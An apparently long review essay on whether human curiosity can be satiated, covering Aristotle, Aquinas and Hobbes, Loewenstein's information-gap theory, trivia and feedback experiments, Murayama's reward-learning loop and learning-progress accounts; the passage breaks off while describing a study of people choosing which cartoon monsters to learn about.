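# Whether human curiosity can be satisfied, and what its evolution implies for extrapolating human reasoning

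## What it would mean for curiosity to be satiable

Curiosity is the desire to know something at least partly for its own sake. In *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) pointed to the hours people spend on news, books, browsing, films and sport, which have little to do with eating, reproducing or staying alive. They called the human demand for information insatiable, though only in passing. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle over whether the desire to know has an end, and psychologists and biologists now study the question with experiments. The answer bears on whether people, given the chance, would want to keep learning, and to think faster so they could learn more.

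Suppose a woman wants to know why 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. She reads that the solar year is about eleven minutes shorter than 365 and a quarter days, so a leap day every fourth year adds slightly too much time, and the calendar corrects for this by skipping three leap days every four hundred years. Satisfied, she shuts the book. She may have had enough of that one question, of reading for the evening, or, less likely, of learning of any kind, for good.

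### Three kinds of satiation

Curiosity about a single question is satiated when a person learns the answer and so stops wanting to know it. In *Curiosity was framed*, Whitcomb (2010) described curiosity as a desire directed at a question, which only knowledge of the answer satisfies, much as only nourishment satisfies hunger. A pill that made a starving man feel full would not feed him. Likewise, a confident false belief may end a person's search without satisfying their curiosity. Whitcomb was arguing against the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, who held that curiosity ends once a person is convinced they have found the truth, whether or not that conviction amounts to knowledge.

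Whitcomb says that he sometimes checks his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, and that he still feels curious even though he knows well before the fifth check that it works. An anxious person can therefore still want an answer after getting it, just as someone who has been deceived can stop wanting it without getting it. An experimenter who records when people stop looking is measuring when they lose the wish to know, which may not be when they learn the answer.

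Short-term satiation is a temporary drop in the desire to explore after a period of exploring. For example, a visitor in her third hour at a museum walks past rooms where she would have lingered when she arrived, and would linger again the next day. Lifetime satiation is a lasting state of having learned enough and not wanting to learn more.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a review of the neuroscience by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, reports that animals turn towards a new sight or sound and stop reacting to it after a few exposures. An animal that has lost interest in one stimulus can still turn towards the next. Similarly, the woman with the leap years may wake up wondering who changed the calendar and how they got everyone to agree. A person can have any number of questions answered and still never stop being curious,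 just as she can finish any number of meals and be hungry the next day. Nor does a tired museum visitor show that people eventually learn enough. Her case doesn't even show that curiosity is satiated in the short term unless physical tiredness has been ruled out.

Lifetime satiation would be much harder to establish. It would require evidence of people who have time, health and access to new material, but who stop looking for good because of what they have already learned. Older adults seem the natural group to study. Psychologists distinguish trait curiosity, a lasting disposition usually measured by questionnaire, from state curiosity, the momentary wish to know. Hirsch, Virk and colleagues (2026) noted in *Age differences in the conceptualization and experience of curiosity* that several studies have found lower trait scores in older adults. Studies of state curiosity, however, have found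 that it holds steady or even rises with age.

A real decline in curiosity with age would also have explanations other than satiation. Hirsch and colleagues cite socioemotional selectivity theory, which holds that people who sense that little time remains turn from gathering information towards emotional goals. Someone who gives up learning Portuguese at eighty to spend her evenings with her grandchildren has not satisfied her curiosity about the language. Self-reports also don't directly measure what people do. *The elaboration of exploratory play* (2020) describes the evidence on exploration across a whole life as much too thin for a verdict, and suggests that data such as people's internet search histories over decades would help.

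### What counts as curiosity

People often want information only as a means to something else. A traveller who looks up a train's departure time loses interest in it once she is aboard. The decision researchers Golman and Loewenstein distinguish curiosity from this conventional demand for information as an input to decisions, because a curious person wants to know even when knowing brings no material benefit. The two motives can mix, as when a doctor reads about a rare disease both to treat a patient and because it fascinates her. This is why the definition includes "at least partly".

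To separate curiosity from other motives, experimenters offer non-instrumental information, which cannot improve any decision its seeker now faces. In one design that Kidd and Hayden describe, a monkey chooses between two gambles. Both offer even odds of a large or a small squirt of juice, delivered after 2.25 seconds, but only one comes with an immediate signal of the outcome. Monkeys reliably choose that gamble, even though the signal affects neither the amount of juice nor when it arrives.

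Need for cognition differs from curiosity. It is a personality trait, also measured by questionnaire, that describes how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. A chess player may love the effort of a problem and care little for any fact it yields, while someone who looks up an actor's name is curious but would prefer to make no effort. Wanting to think faster is different from both. People might want speed to earn more money or finish work earlier, and a curious person might not want it. Few readers of detective novels, for example, want to reach the last page in a minute. Evidence that people enjoy finding things out therefore does not show that they would accept an offer of quicker minds, and refusing would not show that they lack curiosity.

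Much of the vocabulary for kinds of curiosity goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. In *Curiosity and Exploration*, Berlyne (1966) recalled that psychologists had almost ignored exploratory behaviour until about fifteen years earlier, and that the first demonstrations of its strength in higher animals unsettled the theories of motivation then current. He distinguished specific curiosity, the wish for the answer to a particular question, from diversive curiosity, the wish for new stimulation, as in boredom. Monkeys that work at mechanical puzzles without a food reward show specific curiosity, and rats that prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze when they have no task show diversive curiosity. The distinction matters for satiation because finding the answer could end specific curiosity, but no discovery would end diversive curiosity, though it can lapse for a while.

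Berlyne also distinguished perceptual curiosity from epistemic curiosity. New sights and sounds provoke perceptual curiosity, which fades with exposure. Epistemic curiosity aims at knowledge, and he thought it was mainly human. Modirshanechi and colleagues consider this distinction blurry. A lasting memory of a new stimulus is arguably a piece of knowledge, and other animals acquire knowledge too.

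Researchers still disagree on how to define curiosity, partly because nobody can observe a motive directly. The monkey that picks the early signal may mistakenly believe that the signal will help it, or natural selection may have favoured a general habit of gathering information, which the monkey follows even when the information is useless. Kidd and Hayden saw no easy way to say whether such cases are true curiosity, and they defined it loosely as a drive state for information, whatever lies behind the drive. In *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) defined it more strictly, as wanting non-instrumental knowledge. They used "interest" for the enjoyment of knowledge once a person has it, but acknowledged a long dispute over whether curiosity and interest are separate processes. It is also uncertain whether diversive curiosity counts as curiosity.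 *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* (2026) notes that Berlyne, in some of his work, treated curiosity as a feature of specific exploration alone.

Theorists also disagree about what curiosity is like. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, interpreted it as a kind of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap in one's knowledge, whereas others treat it as an emotion or as the pleasant anticipation of a reward. Ordinary people's descriptions vary too. Hirsch and colleagues asked 75 younger and 80 older adults to define curiosity in their own words. More than nine in ten in each group described something like the joy of exploring, but 45% of the younger adults and 10% of the older adults mentioned a sense of need or frustration at not knowing. About half the answers in each group included something that fit none of the six dimensions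 in the scales the researchers used. The participants were students at one Canadian university and older volunteers from a pool at one of its colleges, so the percentages may not generalize, but the poor fit between the scales and people's own definitions is a reason for caution about any finding that rests on the scales alone.

These choices affect what counts as satiation. For example, if an engineer stops reading technical journals when she retires, her drive for information has fallen under the loose formulation, but under the strict one she may have lost only a reason to read. A middle course is to define curiosity as wanting to know something at least partly for its own sake. This includes cases with mixed motives, which probably make up much of human inquiry, and excludes purely practical ones like the train timetable.

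### Function, mechanism and idealised choice

Arguments from evolution depend on a distinction the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen drew in 1963 between what a behaviour is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it and how it develops in the individual. Natural selection favoured hunger because animals that ate left more offspring, but a hungry person wants food, not descendants, and stops being hungry because of signals from the body. Kidd and Hayden report that the most popular theory of curiosity's function is that it motivates learning, which allows better choices later. It does not follow that a curious person wants better choices, or that her curiosity will stop when further learning is no longer worthwhile. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, searches a new patch closely for about fifteen minutes and then sets off in large, directed movements, a strategy that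 gains it information as well as food. A network of three neurons could plausibly run this strategy, so there is no need to suppose that the worm wants to know anything. Knowing why curiosity evolved therefore does not establish whether anything can switch it off, which only study of its mechanism can show.

Forecasting what people would choose if offered more knowledge or a faster mind also differs from idealising them, which means working out what an improved version of them would want. Surveys, purchases and everyday behaviour are direct evidence for a forecast. Idealising is harder, because someone must first specify the improvement and nobody can observe the improved person. Ideal-advisor theories in ethics depend on idealising, since they hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want for them as they are. So does coherent extrapolated volition,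 Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, among other conditions. For example, a boy might refuse to study statistics, be made to do so, and be glad of it at forty. His refusal is good evidence of what boys choose, but not of what a better-informed boy would want. His later gladness doesn't settle the matter either, because the studying may have given him the preferences by which he now judges it.

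### Aristotle, Aquinas and Hobbes

Aristotle opened the *Metaphysics* in the fourth century BC with the claim that all human beings by nature desire to know. His evidence was that people delight in their senses even when they have no plan to act on what they perceive. He thought this desire was universal and independent of use, but not endless, since inquiry begins in wonder and should finish in the opposite condition. A person new to geometry marvels that no unit, however small, measures both the side and the diagonal of a square, but a geometer would be astonished if one did. In this sense, curiosity about a particular question can be satiated. Aristotle added that people took up this kind of inquiry only once they had the necessities of life and some comfort, a claim about circumstances that later evidence can test.

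In the *Summa Theologiae* (begun about 1265), Thomas Aquinas built on Aristotle to argue that only knowing God's essence can fully satisfy the desire to know. A man who sees an eclipse infers that it has a cause, and if he learns only that a cause exists, he keeps wondering until he grasps what it is. Every created thing points back to a cause in this way, so the intellect keeps wondering until it knows what the first cause, God, is. Aquinas held that people do not ordinarily reach that knowledge in this life, so in his view curiosity could in principle be satisfied within a lifetime but in practice is not. As psychology, the argument is weak because it assumes that a partial explanation leaves the mind restless. The woman in the leap-year example learned a cause and was content not to ask for the cause of that cause. Aquinas could answer that he was describing what would complete an intellect,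 not what anyone wants at a given moment, but then his argument is little help in predicting how much people will go on to ask.

Thomas Hobbes denied that curiosity ever comes to rest. In *Leviathan* (1651) he defined it as the desire to know why and how, thought only humans had it, and ranked it above the short pleasures of the body for its delight in "the continual and indefatigable generation of knowledge". He held that happiness is a continual progress of desire from one object to the next, and he rejected the final aim that the old moral philosophers had described. He agreed with Aquinas that anyone who follows causes back must eventually arrive at the idea of a first cause, but he did not conclude that desire stops there. His account fits people who already pursue knowledge better than it fits people in general. Hobbes himself allowed that people inquire into causes "some more, some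 less", and the only causes he thought everyone was curious about were those of their own good and bad fortune.

There are four competing views of curiosity. The first is that it is an appetite that ends when satisfied, and the second is that knowledge makes people more curious. The third is that natural selection adjusted curiosity to the benefits and drawbacks of finding things out, and the fourth is that most people want only limited knowledge and limited thought. These views differ on whether curiosity weakens with use, whether it grows when people have safety, wealth and time, whether people would choose to know more and think faster, and whether the questions would ever run out.

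## The view that curiosity is an appetite that ends when it is fed

Edmund Burke wrote in 1757 that curiosity was superficial, easily pleased and fleeting. In *Curiosity Tempts Indulgence*, Wiggin, Reimann and Jain cite this view alongside modern research that treats curiosity as a drive people can satiate by learning something. The comparison with hunger is a good one. A hungry person lacks something, feels the lack, will pay for food, and loses interest in it after a good meal. The smell of cooking sharpens hunger much as half-heard gossip sharpens curiosity. Wiggin and colleagues add another similarity, that people whose curiosity goes unsatisfied start to want other kinds of reward too.

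### An unpleasant drive

In psychology, a drive is a state of tension that pushes an animal to act until it removes the cause. According to the drive-reduction theory of curiosity, uncertainty is unpleasant and getting rid of it is rewarding. McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *Piquing Curiosity*, trace the theory to the assumption that people want few unknowns around them, because an unknown might be dangerous. Someone who finds a strange insect on the kitchen table feels uneasy, looks at it closely, works out that it doesn't sting, and relaxes.

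Berlyne described curiosity as a "condition of discomfort, due to inadequacy of information". In one experiment he showed people pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary tiger next to a tiger with the body of a camel, and tracked their eyes. They looked longer at the mismatched animals. He took this as a sign that they were uncertain and wanted to resolve it. But people also stare at things they enjoy, so eye movements alone can't show discomfort.

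Berlyne's 1954 study tested curiosity about facts. People answered two-choice questions about invertebrates and marked the ones whose answers they most wanted to know. They then read a list of statements containing the answers, and were later more likely to recall the answers they had wanted. They were most curious about questions that felt familiar. He explained this by proposing that missing information about a familiar subject puts a person's ideas in conflict in a way that a wholly strange subject does not.

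### The information gap

Loewenstein's 1994 theory describes when curiosity should start and stop. A person knows a certain amount about a subject and has a reference point, which is the amount they want to know. When they notice the information gap between the two, they feel deprived and start looking for what is missing. Once they reach the reference point, the feeling lifts and they stop.

Ignorance alone is therefore not enough to make someone curious. A man who speaks no Hungarian and doesn't want to has no information gap, and a woman who would like to know her great-grandmother's maiden name has one but may not think about it for years. *The demand for and avoidance of information* accordingly restricts information gaps to specific unanswered questions that capture attention. In reading notes on Loewenstein's paper, Boris Smus lists events that can draw attention to a gap, such as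 a riddle, an unfinished story, a surprise, or seeing someone chuckle over an article.

On this theory, a little knowledge raises curiosity because it moves the reference point, which is what a person wants to know. Someone who has never heard of Snow White doesn't miss the names of the dwarfs. If she hears that there are seven and learns two of the names, she wants the other five. When she knows six, the missing name may bother her more than missing all seven did. The seventh name closes the gap because she wanted only the names, although she still knows nothing about who first told the story.

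### The trivia experiments

The best-known test is reported in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2009). Nineteen students at the California Institute of Technology lay in a brain scanner and read 40 trivia questions. They silently guessed each answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence from 0 to 100%, and then saw the answer. Curiosity was low at both ends of the confidence scale and highest near the middle. For three quarters of the students, the estimated peak was between 45% and 55% confidence.

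The researchers fitted this equation to the ratings:

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

Here P is confidence as a fraction, and curiosity is measured in standard deviations above or below the student's own average. The product P(1 − P) measures how uncertain a student is about whether the guess is right. It is zero when P is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when P is one half.

One of the questions was which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing. If a student has no idea, P is 0 and the equation gives her curiosity as −0.49, about half a standard deviation below her average. If she is torn evenly between the violin and the flute, P is 0.5 and her curiosity is about +0.51. If she is certain it is the violin, which is correct, P is 1 and her curiosity is −0.88. Her curiosity is near its peak when she is torn, about one standard deviation higher than when she has no idea and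 about 1.4 higher than when she is certain.

The low figure for the student with no idea is hard to interpret because she is certain that her guess is wrong, so P(1 − P) is zero, but she is as ignorant of the answer as anyone can be. To explain why she isn't more curious, the theory needs its further claim that people who know very little have a low reference point. The experiment also gave everyone the question, which itself points out a gap, so the data did not include people who have never thought to ask where violins come from. The researchers compared different questions at different levels of confidence and did not follow anyone from ignorance to knowledge of a single answer. The fall in curiosity at the top of the scale therefore shows that people want an answer less when they think they already have it, even if they are wrong.

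In two further experiments, people's behaviour came closer to that of a hungry person. In one, ten students had 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions. In the other, twenty different students had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer they wanted. Both groups were more likely to spend a token or wait for answers they were curious about, and the pattern was statistically significant for 28 of the 30 students individually. An extra standard deviation of curiosity went with 3.7 more seconds of waiting. The waits were short and the tokens had no cash value, so the results show which answers people preferred but are only weak evidence of how much they would give up for them.

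In the other experiment, Kang and colleagues measured sixteen students' pupils, which widen with arousal and mental effort. When a student was very curious, the pupils began to widen a second or two before the answer appeared, were widest 0.8 seconds after it, and returned to normal about two seconds after it. This is consistent with an answer ending the tension quickly. But the researchers didn't ask the students afterwards whether they still wanted to know more about the subject.

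### Where the inverted U holds

Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023), in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, repeated the procedure online with 20 of the original questions and then with 20 questions about COVID-19, analysing 41 and 38 German participants. Both times, curiosity followed the same inverted U, peaking at moderate confidence. They also asked people how important it was to know each answer. The inverted U remained for answers people rated as unimportant, but for important ones, curiosity was already high at very low confidence and fell only as people became surer.

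Importance alone predicted curiosity better than the whole inverted U did in both experiments, and a model with both did best. Some of that may come from the method, since people who rate curiosity and importance one after the other on the same seven-point scale may give similar numbers out of habit. Some people were probably also curious because the answers were useful. Knowing whether a vaccinated person can still catch the virus has practical uses, and it had more in April 2021. Spitzer and colleagues still reasonably concluded that people don't need some initial knowledge to become curious if they can already tell that the answer matters.

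They built on an experiment by Dubey and Griffiths, who think that curiosity follows the expected value of knowing something. Participants first rated their curiosity about trivia questions, which showed the usual inverted U, peaking at moderate confidence. Some then learned that all the questions were equally likely to come up in a later test, and they most wanted to see the answers they knew least about. Others learned that the questions they had felt confident about were more likely to come up, and they preferred to see answers they were moderately confident of. But correct answers in the test earned a small reward, so the choices are partly evidence about the demand for useful information.

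Unlike these studies, *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) told people how large their knowledge gaps were, in two experiments with about 500 people each. Everyone took a quiz on elephant conservation in Botswana, with three questions on each of six subtopics, and then chose whether to read or skip a short chapter on each subtopic. Before each choice, half of them saw a bar showing their knowledge of that subtopic as 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The others saw only the chapter's title. In the second experiment, everyone also knew they would take the quiz again.

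The table gives the odds that people who saw their score would read a chapter, divided by the odds for people with the same score who did not see it. A figure above 1 means that seeing the score encouraged reading.

| Score on the subtopic | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.35 | 2.50 (not significant) |
| 33% | 3.18 | 8.33 |
| 67% | 1.19 (not significant) | 3.67 |
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

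The figures for 33% and 100% support Loewenstein in both experiments, but the shape of the curve supports him only in the second. The first showed no inverted U, because people who saw their scores read about as often at 0% as at 33%, and less often at higher scores. Few people scored 0%, so the figure for that group is unreliable. Some of those at 33% may also have known nothing, since each question had four options and a person guessing blindly is as likely to get one of three right as none. The published analysis leaves out everyone who read all the chapters or none, more than half of each sample, although Frede and colleagues report that the main findings of the first experiment held when they included these people.

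The most informative group may be the people who never saw their scores, because their reading hardly varied with how much they knew. A gap in someone's knowledge apparently had no effect until they noticed it, as Loewenstein had said. The bar showing 100% was based on three multiple-choice questions, so some people who saw it presumably thought they had nothing left to learn and skipped a chapter that would have taught them something. Like Whitcomb's deceived person, they stopped searching without the knowledge that would have satisfied their curiosity.

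Accurate feedback can also reveal a gap in people's knowledge. Frede and colleagues describe ten experiments in which Metcalfe and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions and told people whether their answers were right. People who learned that a confident answer was wrong became much more curious about the correct one, while those who learned they were right stopped being curious. This is stronger evidence for the appetite view than the fall in Kang's curve, because here curiosity changed when people's view of the gap changed.

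It is less clear how close to the answer curiosity peaks. McNeely-White and Cleary interpret Loewenstein as saying that curiosity keeps growing as the gap narrows, which seems hard to square with a peak at 50% confidence. Perhaps feeling close to an answer is different from being confident in one. Someone with an actor's name on the tip of their tongue feels very close to it but knows they haven't recalled it, whereas someone who is 90% confident believes they probably have. In McNeely-White and Cleary's experiments, people who failed to recall something but had a feeling of déjà vu reported more curiosity and spent more of a limited budget on finding out. They also came up with more wrong answers, so people who feel close to an answer may not be.

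### Boredom as the hunger

Seiler and Dan (2024) argue in *Boredom and curiosity* that boredom is like hunger, while curiosity is like an appetite for a particular food, such as olives. In their view, boredom pushes people away from surroundings where they have nothing left to learn, and curiosity pulls them towards a particular source of information. For example, a patient in a waiting room picks up a magazine because she is bored, and turns to page 40 because a headline on the cover has made her curious.

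Boredom, as Seiler and Dan use the term, covers much of what Berlyne called diversive curiosity, and separating it from other curiosity helps the appetite view. The article on page 40 can satisfy the patient's curiosity about the headline, but she will be bored again if she waits long enough, just as hunger returns after a meal. Their proposal also explains why someone with no question in mind goes looking for one, which a theory about gaps cannot easily explain on its own.

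However, boredom is more than a shortage of information. Seiler and Dan list poor attention, lack of control and a low sense of meaning among its causes, and a student can be bored in a lecture full of facts he has never heard. An experimenter who sees only that someone chose something new can't tell whether boredom or curiosity led to the choice, so Seiler and Dan recommend pairing such tests with questionnaires on both. They also claim that nobody can be bored and curious at once, since boredom is unpleasant and curiosity pleasant. That argument fails if curiosity is a feeling of deprivation, as Loewenstein holds.

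### Why people seek out an unpleasant state

People go out of their way to become curious. They buy detective novels and crosswords, and they watch series that they know will leave them in suspense every week. Drive-reduction theory, which treats curiosity as unpleasant, predicts that they would avoid all this. McNeely-White and Cleary describe how this problem led psychologists to optimal-arousal theories, which hold that too little stimulation and too much are both unpleasant. On these theories, a bored person looks for uncertainty, an overwhelmed one tries to reduce it, and curiosity itself can be enjoyable.

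Loewenstein recognised this difficulty and criticised earlier theorists for not explaining why people seek curiosity out. He argued that they expect the pleasure of finding out to be worth the discomfort of waiting, just as people skip lunch before a wedding feast. That would explain why people read detective novels, and if he is right, far fewer would start one if they knew the last chapter was missing. But he also observed that satisfying curiosity tends to disappoint. If so, readers must either keep overestimating the pleasure of finding out or be enjoying something else along the way.

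Curious people may be enjoying the anticipation of an answer. Kang and colleagues found that questions that made students curious produced more activity in the left caudate, a part of the brain that is also active when people expect a reward. This doesn't settle whether curiosity feels good, because a thirsty man looking at a glass of water also expects a reward, and he is still thirsty. The researchers also accepted that the scans alone could reflect closer attention.

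McNeely-White and Cleary recount that Litman and Jimerson dealt with the objection by dividing curiosity into two kinds. The first is a feeling of deprivation, the state Loewenstein described, in which a person senses that something specific and worth knowing is missing. It is intense, and it grows as the answer seems nearer. The second is a feeling of interest, in which a person senses no lack but expects to enjoy learning something new. A woman leafing through a book about octopuses feels interest. If she reads that an octopus has three hearts and cannot think why it would need them, she may begin to feel deprived.

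This answer is convincing, and it fits the mixture of joy and frustration in the definitions that Hirsch and colleagues collected. But if some curiosity is simply enjoyment of learning, closing a particular gap wouldn't end it, and the comparison with hunger covers only part of what people call curiosity. Golman and Loewenstein, in *The desire for knowledge and wisdom*, include both parts in one framework by associating specific curiosity with filling information gaps and diversive curiosity with opening them. But relief from a gap can't explain the wish to open one, so that wish must have another source, such as boredom or pleasure.

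### What the view predicts

The appetite view predicts that people will stop wanting the answer to a particular question once they have it, or think they have it, and will want it again if they discover they were wrong. The trivia and feedback experiments support this reasonably well. The view also predicts that reminding people of what they don't know will increase their curiosity more than the ignorance itself does, and the study of elephant conservation supports that too.

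Curiosity can also fade without an answer, and it does so more readily than hunger fades without food. Dan, Leshkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Urges now, interests later*, propose that curiosity combines a fairly stable interest with a "hot" urge that rises and decays quickly. Someone who wonders at breakfast why marmalade is called marmalade may have forgotten the question by lunch but would still be pleased to learn the answer.

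The comparison with hunger is least useful for understanding curiosity over a lifetime. Hunger returns because the body uses up its food, but people don't use up an answer, except by forgetting it. If their curiosity returns, something must have opened another gap in their knowledge, whether a surprise, a conversation, a dull afternoon or the last answer itself. Curiosity would be satisfied for life only if new gaps stopped opening, and the theory doesn't imply that they will.

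## The view that knowledge breeds more curiosity

A man moves to an English village and asks a neighbour why the field behind his house has long, low ridges. She tells him that medieval ploughing made them. The answer satisfies him, but on his next walk he notices ridges in other fields, many of them curved at the ends. He looks up why and reads that the ploughmen needed room to turn their oxen. A year later he spends his Saturdays in the county archive, reading estate maps. According to the appetite view, each answer closed a gap in his knowledge and something else then had to open another, while the rival view holds that the answers themselves opened the gaps, so the more he learned, the more he wanted to know. Hobbes described this kind of person, and psychologists have since proposed how someone might become one.

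### The reward-learning loop

Murayama (2022), in *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition*, describes curiosity as a loop. A person notices a gap in their knowledge and estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it. If the estimate is high enough, they look for the answer. Finding it feels good, which raises the reward they expect from that kind of information and makes them more likely to look again. Up to this point, knowledge works like any other reward. A dog that finds food behind a bin, for example, will go back there to look for more.

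Unlike food, which is used up when eaten, knowledge stays with the learner, and Murayama argues that this makes further learning more attractive in three ways. Knowledge reveals gaps the learner couldn't have noticed before, since nobody wonders why ridges curve until they have seen the ridges. It makes related facts seem more valuable. It also makes the learner more capable, for example of reading a map that would have meant nothing to them a year earlier. Murayama calls this a self-boosting effect and contrasts it with working for money, which depends on someone continuing to pay. Donnellan, Sakaki and Murayama (2022), in *From Curiosity to Interest*, use the same feedback loop to explain how one-off searches for information can lead to long-term engagement with a subject.

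The loop can also weaken curiosity. As Erdemli and colleagues explain, accounts of this kind assume that learners compare the reward they expected with the one they got and adjust their expectations. If Loewenstein was right that satisfying curiosity tends to disappoint, each disappointing answer should make the next search less likely. Murayama cites contrary evidence from Ruan, Hsee and Lu, who found that people avoid being teased with missing information that they will receive later, and underestimate how much they would enjoy the experience. People who expect little should often be pleasantly surprised. It isn't clear whether disappointment or pleasant surprise is more common in everyday life, and the loop can sustain itself only where answers are usually at least about as rewarding as people expected.

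### How an answer can open more gaps than it closes

The oddest claim in this account is that learning can increase the number of gaps in what a person knows. Murayama illustrates it with a subject made up of N facts, in which any two facts have the same probability, α, of being connected. A gap is a connection between a fact the learner knows and one she doesn't. If she knows K facts, the expected number of gaps is:

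gaps = αK(N − K)

Each of the K facts she knows could connect to any of the N − K facts she doesn't, and a fraction α of those pairs are connected. When she learns her kth fact, she closes its connections to the k − 1 facts she already knew and opens its connections to the N − k she hasn't learned. The number of open connections changes by α(N − 2k + 1), which stays positive until she knows about half the subject.

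In a subject of 100 facts with α at 0.3, a learner has about 30 gaps when she knows one fact, 270 when she knows ten, and 750 when she knows fifty. The number then falls to 270 at ninety facts and zero at a hundred. In a subject of ten facts, the number of gaps peaks at seven or eight and soon falls to zero. A trivia question is smaller still, so experiments with trivia would show curiosity ending with the answer even if it grows in larger subjects. This weakens the trivia evidence for the appetite view.

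Connections in the model are random, but Murayama also simulated networks in which facts form clusters, as they seem to in real knowledge. The number of gaps still grew while the learner knew little of the whole. A more serious problem is that the formula includes gaps the learner doesn't notice, and in Loewenstein's theory only noticed gaps make people curious. Learners with more gaps also don't necessarily want to fill them. A student who discovers 750 things she doesn't know about organic chemistry may get discouraged and drop the course. Even in the model, each new fact adds fewer gaps than the last, and the number of gaps keeps growing only while the subject is large compared with what the learner knows. Whether all there is to know is large enough for that is a separate question.

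### From passing curiosity to lasting interest

Educational psychologists distinguish situational interest, which a good lesson or a striking exhibit can arouse in almost anyone, from individual interest, which a person already has and acts on unprompted. In Hidi and Renninger's model, interest develops in four phases. It depends on outside support, such as good materials and other people, during the first two, and on the learner's own knowledge and the value she places on the subject during the last two. *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, a recent review, attributes this change to reinforcement, in which repeatedly seeking and finding knowledge gradually produces a stable interest. Murayama extends this account, suggesting that someone who has found many subjects rewarding may come to expect that finding things out will be rewarding in general, which would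 appear on a questionnaire as trait curiosity.

Fastrich and Murayama (2020), in *Development of interest and role of choice during sequential knowledge acquisition*, tested whether interest grows as people start to learn about a topic. In their first study, 47 American adults read ten short passages about each of several countries they hardly knew, such as Lesotho or Moldova. After each passage, they rated how interesting they found the country, from 1 to 7. On the fitted curve, interest rose from about 3.8 after the first passage to about 4.1 after the seventh or eighth, then fell to about 4.0 by the tenth. The rise was statistically significant but small. The ratings were also an imperfect measure of curiosity, since people can find a country interesting without wanting to read more about it.

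In the second study, 75 people could stop reading about a country when they liked, after at most four compulsory passages. Interest grew more steeply than in the first study, especially among the half who could also choose which topic to read about next. Murayama presents the rising interest of those who read to the end as evidence that interest strengthens as knowledge accumulates. But people tended to stop when their interest stalled or dipped, so those who kept reading may have been the ones whose interest happened to be growing. The first study is the fairer test because everyone had to read all ten passages.

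Murayama attributes the levelling-off to the material, since ten facts about a country form a small and fairly closed set. People may also just have tired of the country. Chen and Castel (2026) hold that a little information makes people want more only until they have nothing new to learn. The loop's proponents, Murayama, FitzGibbon and Sakaki (2019), argued in *Process Account of Curiosity and Interest* that new knowledge makes further information more valuable, but Fastrich and Murayama report that they expected this to continue only until people feel they have had enough. The two views therefore disagree more about how soon people have enough of a subject than about whether they can.

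The evidence over longer periods is indirect, and Murayama knew of no study that had directly tested whether the effect builds up over time. He cites research in which schoolchildren who reported more interest in mathematics in seventh grade improved more over the next two years, while those who worked for outside rewards showed no such lasting gain. That is evidence about achievement, and the interested children may not have become more interested. He also cites Witherby and Carpenter, who found that people who knew more about football were more curious about new facts about football, while knowing about cooking made no difference. This fits the loop well, but it would also be expected if people learn about football because they already like it.

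The loop should also make people's interests drift apart. Small accidents, such as which book someone picks up, determine which loops start, and each loop then widens the differences between people. Murayama reports an analysis of nearly 2,000 people's ratings of 244 trivia questions, in which about half the variation came from particular people liking particular questions, and no question interested everyone. If the loop works this way, even very curious people will be indifferent to most subjects.

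### Following progress

Learning progress is the rate at which a learner's errors on an activity are falling. *The Curious U*, a review of theories linking knowledge to curiosity, recounts that researchers including Schmidhuber and Oudeyer first proposed it as a practical way for artificial agents to learn efficiently on their own. Kaplan and Oudeyer then suggested that the human brain does something similar, so that people are most curious about whatever they are getting better at. A learner who follows this rule compares her latest errors on each activity with slightly earlier ones and chooses the activity where her errors are falling fastest.

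Suppose a girl can name European capitals, which she already knows, or guess the results of coin tosses. She can also try to identify birds from recordings of one bird or of several singing at once, though the recordings of several are too hard for her at first. The table gives her errors in two successive sets of 20 tries at each task, both when she begins and after she has mastered the single birds. Progress is the number of errors in the first set minus the number in the second.

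| Activity | Errors at first | Progress at first | Errors later | Progress later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| Single birds | 16, then 11 | 5 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| Several birds at once | 19, then 19 | 0 | 17, then 12 | 5 |
| Coin tosses | 10, then 10 | 0 | 10, then 10 | 0 |

She starts with the recordings of single birds. Over the next few sets her errors fall from 11 to 5, then 2, then 0, so her progress is 6, then 3, then 2. After that she can't improve, and single birds appeal to her no more than capitals do. But she can now pick out one bird among several, so she can learn from the harder recordings and moves on to them. If she had instead chosen whatever she got wrong most often, she would have started with recordings she couldn't yet learn from, and after mastering all the birds she would have kept guessing coin tosses forever.

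She still needs to try the other activities now and then, or she would never discover that one of them had become learnable. Researchers also disagree about how to calculate progress. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) proposes counting the size of a change and ignoring its direction. If the girl begins to forget her birds, simple subtraction makes her progress negative and gives her less reason to practise them, whereas the absolute value would give her a reason to return to them.

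On this account, as on the appetite view, curiosity about any one activity ends with mastery. Mastery leads to more curiosity only when it makes another activity learnable, as it did with the birds.

### Whether people follow progress

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues tested this on 382 people online. Participants chose among four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a given monster liked, and learned at once whether they were right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined their taste in food. In the second, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third, both mattered. In the fourth, the computer picked the preferred food at random each time, so nobody could learn it. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, participants made 250 more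 on whichever families they liked, for a flat payment of a dollar. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as they could about all four families for a later test, and the other 186 to choose as they pleased.

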